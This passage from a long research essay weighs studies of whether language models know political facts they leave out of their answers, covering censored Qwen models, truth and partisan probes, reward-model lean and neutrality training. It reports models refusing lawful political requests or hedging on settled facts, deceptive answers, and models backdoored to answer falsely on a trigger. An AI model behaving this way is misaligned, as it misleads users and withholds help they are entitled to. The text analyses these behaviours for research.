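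Confession was less accurate than self-judgement in both models. In the smaller one it was worse than chance, as confessions of problems followed 21 percent of untruthful answers and 52 percent of truthful ones. The lower accuracy may partly reflect a difference in the questions. Only the self-judgement question covered evasiveness, so an answer that dodged the subject without saying anything false could reasonably fail self-judgement and pass confession. The results therefore don't establish that the model was defending its own statements.

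The smaller model's false-alarm rates are imprecise because it gave so few truthful answers. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 31 truthful answers, so a 29 percent false-alarm rate would mean nine of them were false alarms.

Even the better rates would produce many mistakes if most answers were truthful. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are untruthful. At the larger model's rates, self-judgement would flag about 16 untruthful and 7 truthful answers, so about 70 percent of the flags would be correct. At the smaller model's rates, it would flag 19 untruthful and 23 truthful answers, so most flags would be wrong. Self-judgement is therefore better for comparing groups of answers than for deciding whether a single answer is truthful.

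Tone might also explain part of the result. A false answer about Xinjiang often reads like a government press release, and a model could label it as biased from tone alone. Rewriting the false answers in the style of an encyclopedia, and the true ones in official language, would show how much the label depends on tone.

### A probe trained on unrelated statements

The researchers trained the probe on 306 pairs of examples. Each pair contained the same true sentence twice, such as one about the blue whale being the world's largest mammal. In one copy, the user had told the model to give accurate information, and in the other, to give false information. The probe learned to tell these two situations apart.

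The probe then separated truthful from untruthful answers about Chinese politics fairly well, with a balanced accuracy of 71 percent in the larger model and 83 percent in the smaller. In the larger model, it wrongly flagged 43 percent of truthful answers as untruthful, while in the smaller it raised few false alarms but missed almost a third of the untruthful answers.

Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. I think that goes too far. Both sentences in each training pair were true, so the probe could only learn to separate the instructions. When the researchers tested it on questions that invite common misconceptions, it ranked a false answer as more deceptive than a true one only 61 percent of the time in the larger model and 53 percent in the smaller, where chance is 50. Since the probe barely detects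 ordinary falsehoods, it is probably detecting something else in the censored answers. It might be picking up that the model is working under a restriction, which would be more relevant to evasion than truth is, or it might be picking up official-sounding language.

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported that two of their four types of deception probe flagged 86 to 100 percent of clearly deceptive answers, with at most 4 percent false alarms. The answers came from Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, which were asked the same 90 questions. These figures exclude the large majority of answers, which the judging model had placed between clearly deceptive and fully truthful.

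### Token probabilities on censored facts

There is much less evidence from token probabilities. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) gave Qwen3-8B-Base a short heading, such as "Tiananmen Square events", and compared the probability of a true sentence with that of several false ones. The model passed if the true sentence was more probable than every false one. It passed on 14 of 31 facts overall, including 8 of the 9 that Sanchez classed as neutral but only 1 of the 5 classed as provocative.

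Sanchez concludes that the model has the same knowledge throughout and suppresses it as the framing becomes more hostile. His examples don't support this, because the neutral and provocative items are different facts. The neutral Tiananmen item is that the government used military force against protesters in 1989, while the provocative one is that China now censors discussion of the massacre. The model may have seen more text stating the first fact.

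Qwen3-8B-Base is a base model that hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so such training can't have caused its failures. The text it learned from is a more likely cause. The test also compares the probabilities of whole sentences, which favours short and predictable wording, as with the earlier sentences about Paris. This small study therefore doesn't show that token probabilities reveal facts that a censored model withholds.

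Sanchez also observed a response closer to hedging. When he asked a 14-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Qwen model about Tiananmen, it called the details of 1989 "complex and sensitive" and recommended reliable historical sources. It made no false claim about what happened, but it did not answer the question.

### Refusing in one language and hedging in another

The same restriction can produce a refusal in one language and a hedge in another. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues asked models for help with lawful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests about China, 24.0 percent of those about a foreign country and 28.5 percent of those about invented places. General caution about political activities can't explain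 the gap, because the requests were otherwise identical.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often avoided the request without refusing it. They redirected users to official channels or qualified their help so heavily that it was of little use. Such replies, which a count of refusals would miss, made up 23 percent of answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English.

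In English, the four Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Liu, Yu and colleagues also asked the models in Chinese to classify such requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the requests as involving no organising. Confusing criticism with organising is therefore a poor explanation for the refusals.

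The experiment can't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, 22.9 percent of the time compared with 0 percent for a foreign country. It also tested requests for help, so it shows how models avoid a subject rather than whether they know particular facts about it.

### Applying the tests to a model that hedges

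The Qwen answers were mostly false, incomplete or refused, probably because of state censorship. Official Chinese accounts replace one version of events with another. A model trained for political neutrality may instead avoid choosing between versions, for example by writing "experts disagree" about global warming. A method that detects replaced facts won't necessarily detect this kind of hedging.

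The Qwen results also don't show how often models withhold political facts, because Casademunt and colleagues chose the 100 questions out of 960 that Qwen3-32B had answered worst. They measured the starting scores on new answers, so the selection doesn't inflate the gains from honesty training, but the 37 percent rate of answers with contradictions applies only to unusually difficult questions. They also had no matched questions on uncensored subjects. A small model omits many facts about subjects like the history of Brazil too, so without that comparison it is hard to say how many of the original omissions were due to censorship.

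Their accuracy figures for detecting untruthful answers don't transfer directly either. An answer could count as untruthful because it was false or because it was too vague to state many facts, and the published figures combine the two. The main analysis also left out answers on which the measures of accuracy disagreed, and hedges may well cause such disagreement. Including every answer and splitting them at a score of 50 gave broadly similar results, but that doesn't show how well the methods work on hedges alone.

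The list of reference facts would also need to state that most climate scientists attribute recent warming mainly to human activity, because saying that scientists disagree doesn't contradict the claim about warming itself.

With those changes, the approach is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's usual reply. A researcher could train the model to be honest in general, without mentioning climate, and test whether it then answers a climate question plainly instead of hedging. The researcher would also have to check that the model still hedges on questions the evidence hasn't settled, because otherwise the training may only have made it more assertive.

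Self-judgement is easier to apply because it requires no training and no access to activations. A researcher could present the following statements as another model's answers and ask the model whether each is accurate. The right-hand column lists the judgements we would expect from a model with accurate information about the state of the evidence.

| Statement | Expected judgement |
|---|---|
| "Experts disagree about the main cause of warming since 1950." | Inaccurate |
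| "Human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950." | Accurate |
| "Experts disagree about the main cause of ocean tides." | Inaccurate |
| "Economists disagree about how many jobs a modest rise in the minimum wage eliminates." | Accurate |

If a model writes the first statement in its own replies but rejects it here, doubt about the climate doesn't explain its hedging well. The third and fourth statements show whether it rejects every report of disagreement or only the false ones. A model that accepts the first and rejects the third is harder to interpret. It may have learned that climate scientists are divided, or the training that made it cautious about politics may also affect how it judges other answers. The censored Qwen models mostly still judged answers well, but their developers may have trained them to avoid stating certain facts without training them to accept false answers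 from others.

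## A partisan signal in a model that gives neutral answers

A model trained for political neutrality may give balanced answers because it has no political leaning or because training stopped it from showing one. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and concluded that tuning leaves the model's partisan structure in place but disconnects it from what the model writes.

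If she is right, a balanced answer about the climate could hide a political leaning. That wouldn't show that the answer also hides a belief about the climate, because Tam measured only the model's political leaning, not its confidence in claims about the climate.

### Scoring text by party

Tam built her probe in an earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the tuned model and trained a logistic regression at each of its 32 layers to predict the author's party from the activations. At layer 18 the probe had an AUC of 0.935, meaning it scored the Republican tweet higher in 93.5 percent of pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet.

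The probe's weights form a direction ω. The partisan score of any text with activations h is

s = h · ω

Republican tweets averaged 0.080 on this scale and Democratic tweets averaged −0.086.

The simpler method of subtracting one party's average activations from the other's reached an AUC of only 0.715. For truth, Marks and Tegmark found that it worked about as well as logistic regression in larger models. Party is apparently a less uniform property than truth, and the probe may be combining many cues that distinguish the two parties' tweets, such as topics, slogans and format.

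### The same prompts before and after tuning

Tam then wrote 84 unfinished sentences about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters. Examples include "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". She gave all 84 to both versions of the model and computed each prompt's partisan score.

| Scores for the 84 prompts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
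| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The answers to the political prompts changed too. The base model finished the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege", and described the conservative Heritage Foundation's aims in the Foundation's own voice. The tuned model called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and summarised arguments on each side. On the steak prompt, the two versions gave similar advice and had nearly the same score.

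The drop in scores from 0.235 to 0.07 doesn't establish that a political signal shrank, because Tam fitted the probe to the tuned model. She cautions that the base model's scores may therefore have no political meaning. Measuring partisanship in the base model would require a second probe trained on that model's activations.

Even the tuned model's scores are hard to interpret. They average 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets, yet the answers were balanced. So a high score on one of these prompts doesn't mean the same thing as a high score on a tweet.

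The prompt format might also explain some of the change. The tuned model's answers restart the sentence instead of continuing it, which suggests that it received each prompt as a chat message. Chat messages end with the same marker whatever the topic. If Tam took activations from the last token, as she did for the tweets, the tuned model's 84 scores would all come from that marker, while the base model's would come from a variety of words. That alone would probably make the tuned model's scores closer together. Running both models with and without the chat format would test this.

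The science prompts are the closest to charged facts, and one of them begins "Evolution by natural selection is". Tam doesn't analyse them separately or quote the answers. She describes the tuned model's output on all 84 prompts as neutral and multi-perspective. If the answer on evolution fits that description, it is falsely balanced, but she may have meant only the political prompts.

### What the autoencoder found

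To see what the partisan score consists of, Tam trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that learns many directions, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Hers had 32,768 features and used 64 at a time. Researchers guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Tam picked five features that seemed to represent political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or progressive advocacy. They were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model, but all five were zero on every prompt in the tuned model. The tuned model also used fewer features overall, 244 compared with 706.

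The feature labels are approximate. The feature labeled as social justice advocacy was also active on base-model prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car. The chat format could again be partly responsible, since identical last tokens would tend to activate the same features.

The autoencoder was more useful for explaining the tuned model's apparent Republican lean. One feature accounted for 79 percent of what the features added to the average score. The tweets that activated it most used numbered lists, cited sources and sounded formal, but had little in common politically. Eighteen of the 20 she counted were by Republicans. The tuned model also writes formally and in lists, and this style made it score as slightly Republican.

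But this feature contributes only a small part of the average score. About two-thirds of the score (0.114 of 0.169) came from a constant that the autoencoder adds to every text. Tam attributes the constant to where congressional tweets fall on the scale. But the tweets' average score must be between −0.086 and 0.080, whatever the mix of parties, so the constant can't simply be that average.

### Whether training cut the connection

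Tam's evidence for a disconnection comes from steering, in which she added single features to the activations of the base and tuned models while they answered 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature at full strength, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the tuned model described what the programmes are designed to do. With the progressive feature, the base model argued for the programmes and the tuned model again described them.

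She also notes that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both versions, and takes this as a sign that the tuned model's representation still responds. But this result follows from arithmetic alone, because adding a fixed vector to h changes h · ω by a fixed amount in any model.

Her earlier experiments show that the partisan direction can still change what the tuned model writes. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, she steered the same model along the whole partisan direction, with pushes of 15 to 30 percent of the activations' size. When she pushed it left, the model said that "Medicare for All" would give every American comprehensive insurance. When she pushed it right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a Republican congressman.

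The two results are compatible if tuning made the output less sensitive to the partisan signal without disconnecting the two. The single features point mostly away from the partisan direction. At full strength they moved the score by at most 1.46, while a push of the same length along the whole direction moved it by 12. The features may have been enough to change the base model's output but not the tuned model's. Tam calls the neutrality fragile and cites her earlier result as a way around it, which fits this reading better than her claim that training "severs" the pathway.

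Both papers study one model with 8 billion parameters, but there is some evidence from other models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four small Llama and Qwen models. About 4 percent of the neurons they examined differed between the copies on every topic. Transplanting those neurons' activations from a right-leaning copy into the original model moved its answers to the right. So political stance has an internal basis in several models, but the experiment doesn't show how tuning for neutrality affects that basis.

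### Leaning and credence

A partisan score measures whether text resembles what Republicans or Democrats write, not whether the model treats the text as true. For example, a model could score both the claim that human activity is the main cause of recent warming and the false claim that nuclear power kills more people per unit of electricity than coal as Democratic, but have high credence only in the first.

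Most of Tam's prompts don't contain a claim. "Abortion access in America should be", for example, can't be true or false, so the model can't have a credence in it, and a balanced answer is reasonable. Her results are therefore not evidence of evasion as defined here, but they do show that a model can contain detailed information about partisanship that doesn't appear in its answers.

A researcher could run complete factual claims through a partisan probe and a truth probe, fitting both separately to each version of the model. Evasion would be a plausible explanation if tuning turned plain answers into hedges but left the truth scores unchanged. This test only works if the truth probe isn't also measuring political leaning, and some older experiments suggest that the two signals can overlap.

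### Reward models trained on truth

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during instruction tuning, give higher scores to one side of politics. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In one pair quoted by MIT News' *Study*, the left-leaning statement is that the law should mandate paid family leave, and the right-leaning one is that employers should decide.

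Three existing reward models, all trained on human preferences, gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. People's preferences might include political ones, so Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, which contains questions that tempt models into false answers
- FEVER, which contains facts about people, places and other entities from Wikipedia
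- SciQ, which contains science questions
- 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each dataset, five times with different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the result favoured the left-leaning statements, usually more strongly in larger models.

The lean varied by topic. The figures below show how much higher the left-leaning statement scored on average. Each is the sum of the paper's coefficient for that topic and its main coefficient for political leaning.

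| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The effect of truth training was consistent but small. Reward scores have no natural unit, but reward models are usually trained so that a difference of d between two answers' scores corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d) that the first answer is better. By that formula, the truth-trained models gave the left-leaning statement a probability of being better of about 0.56 on labour unions, 0.52 on climate and 0.46 on the death penalty. A model with no lean would give 0.50.

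### Where the lean might come from

Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. One was political content in the truth datasets. They searched for it with keywords, checked the matches by hand and removed what they found, about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets, but the lean remained.

The other possible explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", a model could learn to score both lower. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so style may well explain that result. On the other three datasets, its results had no clear relationship to those of the larger models.

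Hagendorff (2025) gives a third explanation in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that training a model to be truthful moves it towards expert consensus, which agrees more often with the left on subjects such as climate and public health. This would explain why the preference-trained models leaned furthest left on climate. But it fits the truth-trained models poorly, because their lean on climate was close to the 0.05 for political leaning alone, and their largest lean was on labour unions. Most of the statement pairs also express policy preferences, which facts alone can't settle.

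The lean may instead come from the underlying language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words such as "love". The difference persisted when the training data and method were identical, and the researchers traced it to the base models. The study compared individual achievement with relationships rather than left with right, but political associations from pretraining could survive in the same way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between models' political behaviour and the content of their training data.

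Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia models for the truth-trained versions, so they can't rule this out. A simple control would be to train the same model to prefer the *false* statements. If truth and left-leaning politics overlap inside the model, its political lean should reverse. If the lean stays the same, it probably comes from the base model or from how GPT-3.5 wrote the statement pairs.

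The political lean a study finds also depends on the test it uses. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. Two of them appear to be models that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left. On average, the seven most closely matched the views of less-educated people from the American South, which would be surprising if the models simply had a left-wing bias.

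### Truth probes on partisan claims

The most direct evidence on truth probes comes from Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*. They trained three kinds of probe on true and false statements from Wikipedia articles, excluding articles on controversial subjects, and then applied the probes to 360 claims on 12 disputed topics, including climate change, COVID-19 and election integrity. They expected liberals to endorse half of the claims and conservatives to endorse the opposing half.

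When Llama 3.1 8B had no special instructions, two of the three probes reading its activations gave the liberal-side claims median scores of 86 and 68 percent. Instructing the model to respond as a liberal Democrat raised those medians to 98 and 75 percent. Instructing it to respond as a conservative Republican lowered the medians for all three probes to well below 50 percent. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts under both instructions, although one probe's accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative instruction.

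A researcher who checked such a probe only on ordinary facts would therefore conclude that it worked, even though a one-sentence instruction could reverse its classification of a politically charged claim. By contrast, Sturgeon and colleagues found that training a model to play historical figures hardly changed its truth scores for those figures' false beliefs. The results may differ because Kozlowski and colleagues took activations from the last token before the reply, where a probe may partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

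The scores without instructions don't show that the probes favour the left. The labels record which side the researchers expected to endorse a claim, not whether it is true. For example, the conservative-side claim that massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election is false. If more of the liberal-side claims are true, an unbiased probe should give that side higher scores.

### Measuring the overlap

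A small calculation shows how an overlap would affect a truth probe. Let T be 1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and let L be 1 for a claim favoured by the left and −1 for one favoured by the right. Suppose the probe's total, before the logistic function converts it to a score, is

z = tT + pL

where t is the probe's response to truth and p is its response to political leaning. An ideal truth probe has p = 0. City statements have no political side, so testing on them reveals nothing about p.

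| Claim | Score if t = 2, p = 0.8 | Score if t = 0.5, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| True, favoured by the left | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| True, favoured by the right | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| False, favoured by the left | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| False, favoured by the right | 0.06 | 0.21 |

In the middle column, the probe scores every true claim higher than every false one, but a researcher who read the scores as credences would think the model was much more confident in true claims favoured by the left than in true claims favoured by the right. In the right-hand column, the scores depend less on whether a claim is true, as they may for disputed claims, and a false claim favoured by the left scores higher than a true one favoured by the right.

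Comparing true claims from both sides, as suggested earlier, reveals the problem. Adding false claims makes it possible to estimate p from the four groups' average totals:

p = ¼ [(true left + false left) − (true right + false right)]

In the right-hand column the totals are 1.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −1.3, so p = ¼ [1.6 − (−1.6)] = 0.8. If each group had 50 claims, and the totals within each group had a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent margin of error for p would be about 0.14.

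The claims need to be equally well known. If the true claims favoured by the left appear more often in the training text, the model may be more confident in them for that reason. It might also have a political bias that makes it more confident in one side's facts, which would produce the same pattern as a faulty probe. Yes-or-no questions would help to distinguish these cases. If the model assigns equal token probabilities to the correct answers for both sides' claims but the probe scores the claims differently, the probe is more likely to be the source of the difference.

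Researchers can also keep a claim fixed and change only who makes it. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) varied the poster's job across fact-checked claims. It tested OLMo-2 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from several stages of training. Probes could identify the type of job almost perfectly at every stage. In the base model, the direction for a lower-status job pointed partly away from the direction for "false" (a cosine of −0.24), and the model was slightly more inclined to treat those posters' claims as true. After tuning, this alignment disappeared and the model became slightly more inclined to treat their claims as false. The shift was under one percentage point, but it shows that a model can detect an attribute equally well before and after training while using it differently to judge truth.

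To apply the method to politics, researchers would attribute the same claim about warming to a Democrat in one prompt and a Republican in another, at each stage of training. Because the claim is the same, any difference in the truth score would come from the speaker's party.

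## When a gap is evidence of evasion

A truth probe that passes the earlier checks can still disagree with what a model writes, for several reasons. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) classified such disagreements in two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used three sets of two-answer questions: BoolQ (questions people had typed into a search engine), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false statements written by volunteers and paid workers online). For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model's output and a linear probe gave to the correct answer, and grouped each probability as low, middle or high.

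| Kind of disagreement | Correct answer's probability in the output | In the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Low | Middle |
| "Deception" | Low | High |
| Heterogeneity | Middle | High |
| Heterogeneity | High | Middle |

The model's output is confidently wrong in both *confabulation* and *"deception"*, but the probe has low confidence in the first case and high confidence in the correct answer in the second. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because the pattern doesn't establish that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. In *heterogeneity*, the output and the probe do well on different questions.

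Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. "Deception" was rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the models' answers were right 50 to 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. An unsuitable prompt could explain that, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts would probably change the split. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percent on SciQ and 4.0 percent on CREAK.

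This scheme would usually classify a hedge on a charged fact as heterogeneity, such as when a probe gives the warming claim 0.90 and the reply leaves a reader at 0.50. That category also includes questions on which the output contains less information than the activations, so the category can't distinguish evasion from a weaker answer. A flat statement that climate scientists are divided would count as deception if a probe confidently scored it as false. A model with little information about what they think could produce the same statement by confabulating.

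### Five causes of a gap

A model's wording can be weaker than its internal confidence for at least five reasons.

| Cause | Example for the warming claim | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The probe gives 0.90 because the wording is familiar | No |
| Overconfident internal signal | The token probability is 0.96, but the model is right on only 70 percent of such questions | No |
| Hedge about wording or scope | The reply questions what "main cause" means | No |
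| Policy of balance | The developer wants several views on every political subject | Yes, if evidence settles the question |
| Training that rewards caution | Raters preferred hedged answers about politics | Yes |

Trained caution and a policy of balance count as evasion here because they, rather than doubt, keep the answer out of the reply. Neither requires an intention to mislead. The face-saving that Lachenmaier and colleagues suspected in answers to questions about German parties would also count.

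Measurement error can make honest ignorance look like evasion. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared how uncertain Llama 3.1 8B sounded with its semantic entropy, which measures how much its sampled answers vary in meaning. The correlation was 0.59 on one trivia set but only 0.05 on PopQA, where the model declined to answer 42.8 percent of the questions. When every sample is "I don't know", the answers all mean the same thing, so semantic entropy is low even though the wording expresses complete uncertainty. A researcher who read low entropy as confidence would wrongly conclude that the model was withholding an answer.

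The format can also create a gap, because a forced choice rules out the balanced answer that free text allows, as Tam notes.

An overconfident internal signal can make a correct hedge look excessive. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which an object is in one of three boxes. In 300 of them, the clues ruled out only one box, so the model couldn't know whether the object was in the box it was asked about. It used a firm word such as "is" in 14 percent of these stories, but rated its confidence 5 out of 5 in 80 percent. So in at least two-thirds of them, it hedged correctly but still gave the highest confidence rating. Some of the 5s may mean that the model was sure the question had no definite answer, because the rating prompt didn't ask it to answer first, but even then the rating was a poor standard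 for judging the hedge.

Hedges about wording or scope express doubt about the question rather than the fact. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 16.4 percent of their correct answers when the question left out context it referred to, and 8.2 percent when the question was complete. Only 5.7 percent of all attempted answers to the incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

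Absolute wording may have a similar effect. Qi and Lerman found that three of the four models they tested gave way more easily on reasonable health claims stated in absolute terms than on claims that exaggerated a real effect. They suggest that an absolute claim gives a model an obvious moderate position to retreat to. A model can qualify "vaccines are safe" by mentioning rare reactions, or qualify the claim that human activity is "the main cause" of warming by mentioning natural factors. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking a more exact question, such as whether human activity caused more than half of the warming since 1950.

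### How much a gap should count

A gap is evidence of evasion only if evasion makes it more likely. In odds form:

odds of evasion after seeing the gap = odds before × P(gap if evading) / P(gap if not evading)

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's hedges on charged facts are evasive, and that 80 percent of evasive hedges have a gap of at least 0.3, compared with 20 percent of other hedges. A hedge with a gap that large then has a 31 percent probability of being evasive. If better measurements cut the rate among other hedges to 5 percent, the probability would be 64 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the ordinary gap on neutral questions matters.

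### Hedging as a policy

Developers publish rules that favour balance on political subjects. Anthropic's guidance makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default for Claude. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) also cites neutrality goals in OpenAI's specification for its models and Anthropic's instructions to Claude on even-handedness. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

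Developers have good reasons for such rules. One company's model may talk to a large share of a country's voters, and it can influence them. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment with 935 voters in which short conversations with language models reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20 percent of his supporters. Models also state disputed claims too firmly. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats an unhedged answer to a disputed question, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation, as a sign of overconfidence. Its test assumes that a well-calibrated model hedges on at least 67 percent of such questions. A developer who can't check every political answer may prefer some unnecessary hedges to some false assertions.

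These reasons are much weaker for settled facts. A rule for a whole topic covers both the value question of whether a government should tax carbon and the factual question of what caused recent warming. The executive order doesn't require hedging on the factual question. Under its truth-seeking principle, models should acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

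A blanket policy also makes hedges less informative. If a model writes "experts disagree" about both the minimum wage and the causes of warming, a reader can't tell that the first statement is accurate and the second isn't. A narrower policy would avoid this while keeping the model neutral between political camps. The model could state that climate scientists attribute recent warming mainly to human activity, add that the American public is divided, and stay neutral on what governments should do.

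### How training can reward caution

A reward can also encourage hedging unintentionally. Phan and colleagues wrote matched prompts about opposing subjects in American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models to take both positive and negative positions on each. A judging model then gave two scores. *Sentiment Consistency* measures whether paired replies treat their subjects alike in tone and framing. *Helpfulness Consistency* measures how directly and substantively each reply helps the user.

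A model that hedges everything scores high on symmetry, because two evasive replies look much the same. Phan and colleagues report that training on symmetry alone pushes a model towards hedging everything. Training on helpfulness alone instead leads the model to adopt whatever slant the prompt asks for.

Their method, Political Consistency Training, combines the two. On the symmetry prompts, the judge compares each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and the balance reward is highest for replies midway between them. The training multiplies this by a helpfulness reward, which is small for fence-sitting replies and zero for broken ones. The following rewards are illustrative.

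| Reply | Balance | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are many views on this." | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A substantive answer with a slight lean | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The substantive reply earns more than the empty one when the reward is the product, but it would earn less if the reward were balance alone. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 of these prompts and about 500 others that rewarded only helpfulness.

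| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% |

The final scoring and the training rewards came from different companies' models, so the gains don't come only from fitting one model's scoring. Instructions alone did less than training. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, symmetry rose, but helpfulness fell by about the same amount.

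*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this trade-off. Llama 3.1 8B treated opposing political requests even-handedly 82 percent of the time before further training on slanted articles, and at most 65 percent afterwards. But the original model refused 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the best of the retrained versions. Refusals that rare can't account for most of its even-handedness, but a high score for even-handedness doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

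Phan and colleagues didn't measure credence, so their results don't show whether the model was confident in any answer it hedged. They also prompted mostly for arguments rather than facts. Their results do show that a reward can change how much a model hedges on politics. A developer who rewarded balance on factual questions in the same way could train a model to write "experts disagree" without ever deciding that it should.

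### Re-scoring an answer in a fresh context

If an instruction causes a model to hedge, the model should hedge less when the instruction is removed. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to deceptive answers in *Confidently Deceptive*. They asked models to rate how likely each answer was to be correct (*belief*) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (*commitment*). Another model read the reasoning and the answer and flagged attempts to mislead. In the main comparisons without any instruction to lie, average commitment exceeded average belief for flagged answers but never for the rest.

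A low belief rating might only reflect the instruction or role the model was given. To check this, the researchers showed each model the original question and its own answer in a new conversation, without the instruction or the earlier ratings, and asked again how likely the answer was to be correct.

| Answers | Average belief in the fresh context |
|---|---|
| Deceptive, without an instruction to lie | 0.16 to 0.56 |
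| Not deceptive, same prompts | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| Deceptive, with an instruction to lie (ethical dilemmas) | 0.05 |
| Deceptive, with an instruction to lie (two other test sets) | 0.07 to 0.27 |

Removing the instruction often raised the models' belief in their deceptive answers on the two other test sets, but that belief stayed low. The models therefore still rated most of those answers as probably false when nothing in the prompt encouraged deception.

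The same procedure would work on hedges. A researcher could take the reply "Experts disagree about the main cause of warming since 1950", place it in a new conversation without any request for balance, and ask the model how likely the reply is to be correct. A rating of 0.10 would be evidence against doubt as the reason for the hedge. The Chinese models that rejected their own censored answers did so in a similar test, but the prompt attributed those answers to another model.

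However, a fresh context removes only what was in the prompt, not the effects of training. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. The trigger was still in the prompt during the ratings, so a fresh context might have lowered them. Even so, a high rating for "experts disagree" wouldn't rule out evasion, because the training that produced the hedge could also have produced the rating.

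### A direct test

The most informative experiment would compare four groups of questions, sorted by whether they are politically charged and whether evidence settles them.

| | Charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Is human activity the main cause of warming since 1950? | Is the Moon the main cause of ocean tides? |
| Weak evidence | Does a modest rise in the minimum wage eliminate many jobs? | Was drought the main cause of the Bronze Age collapse? |

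For each question, the researcher would use separate prompts to measure the model's credence in the answer it favours. The model would also answer freely, and a judge would score how decisively the reply states that answer. The gap is credence minus decisiveness.

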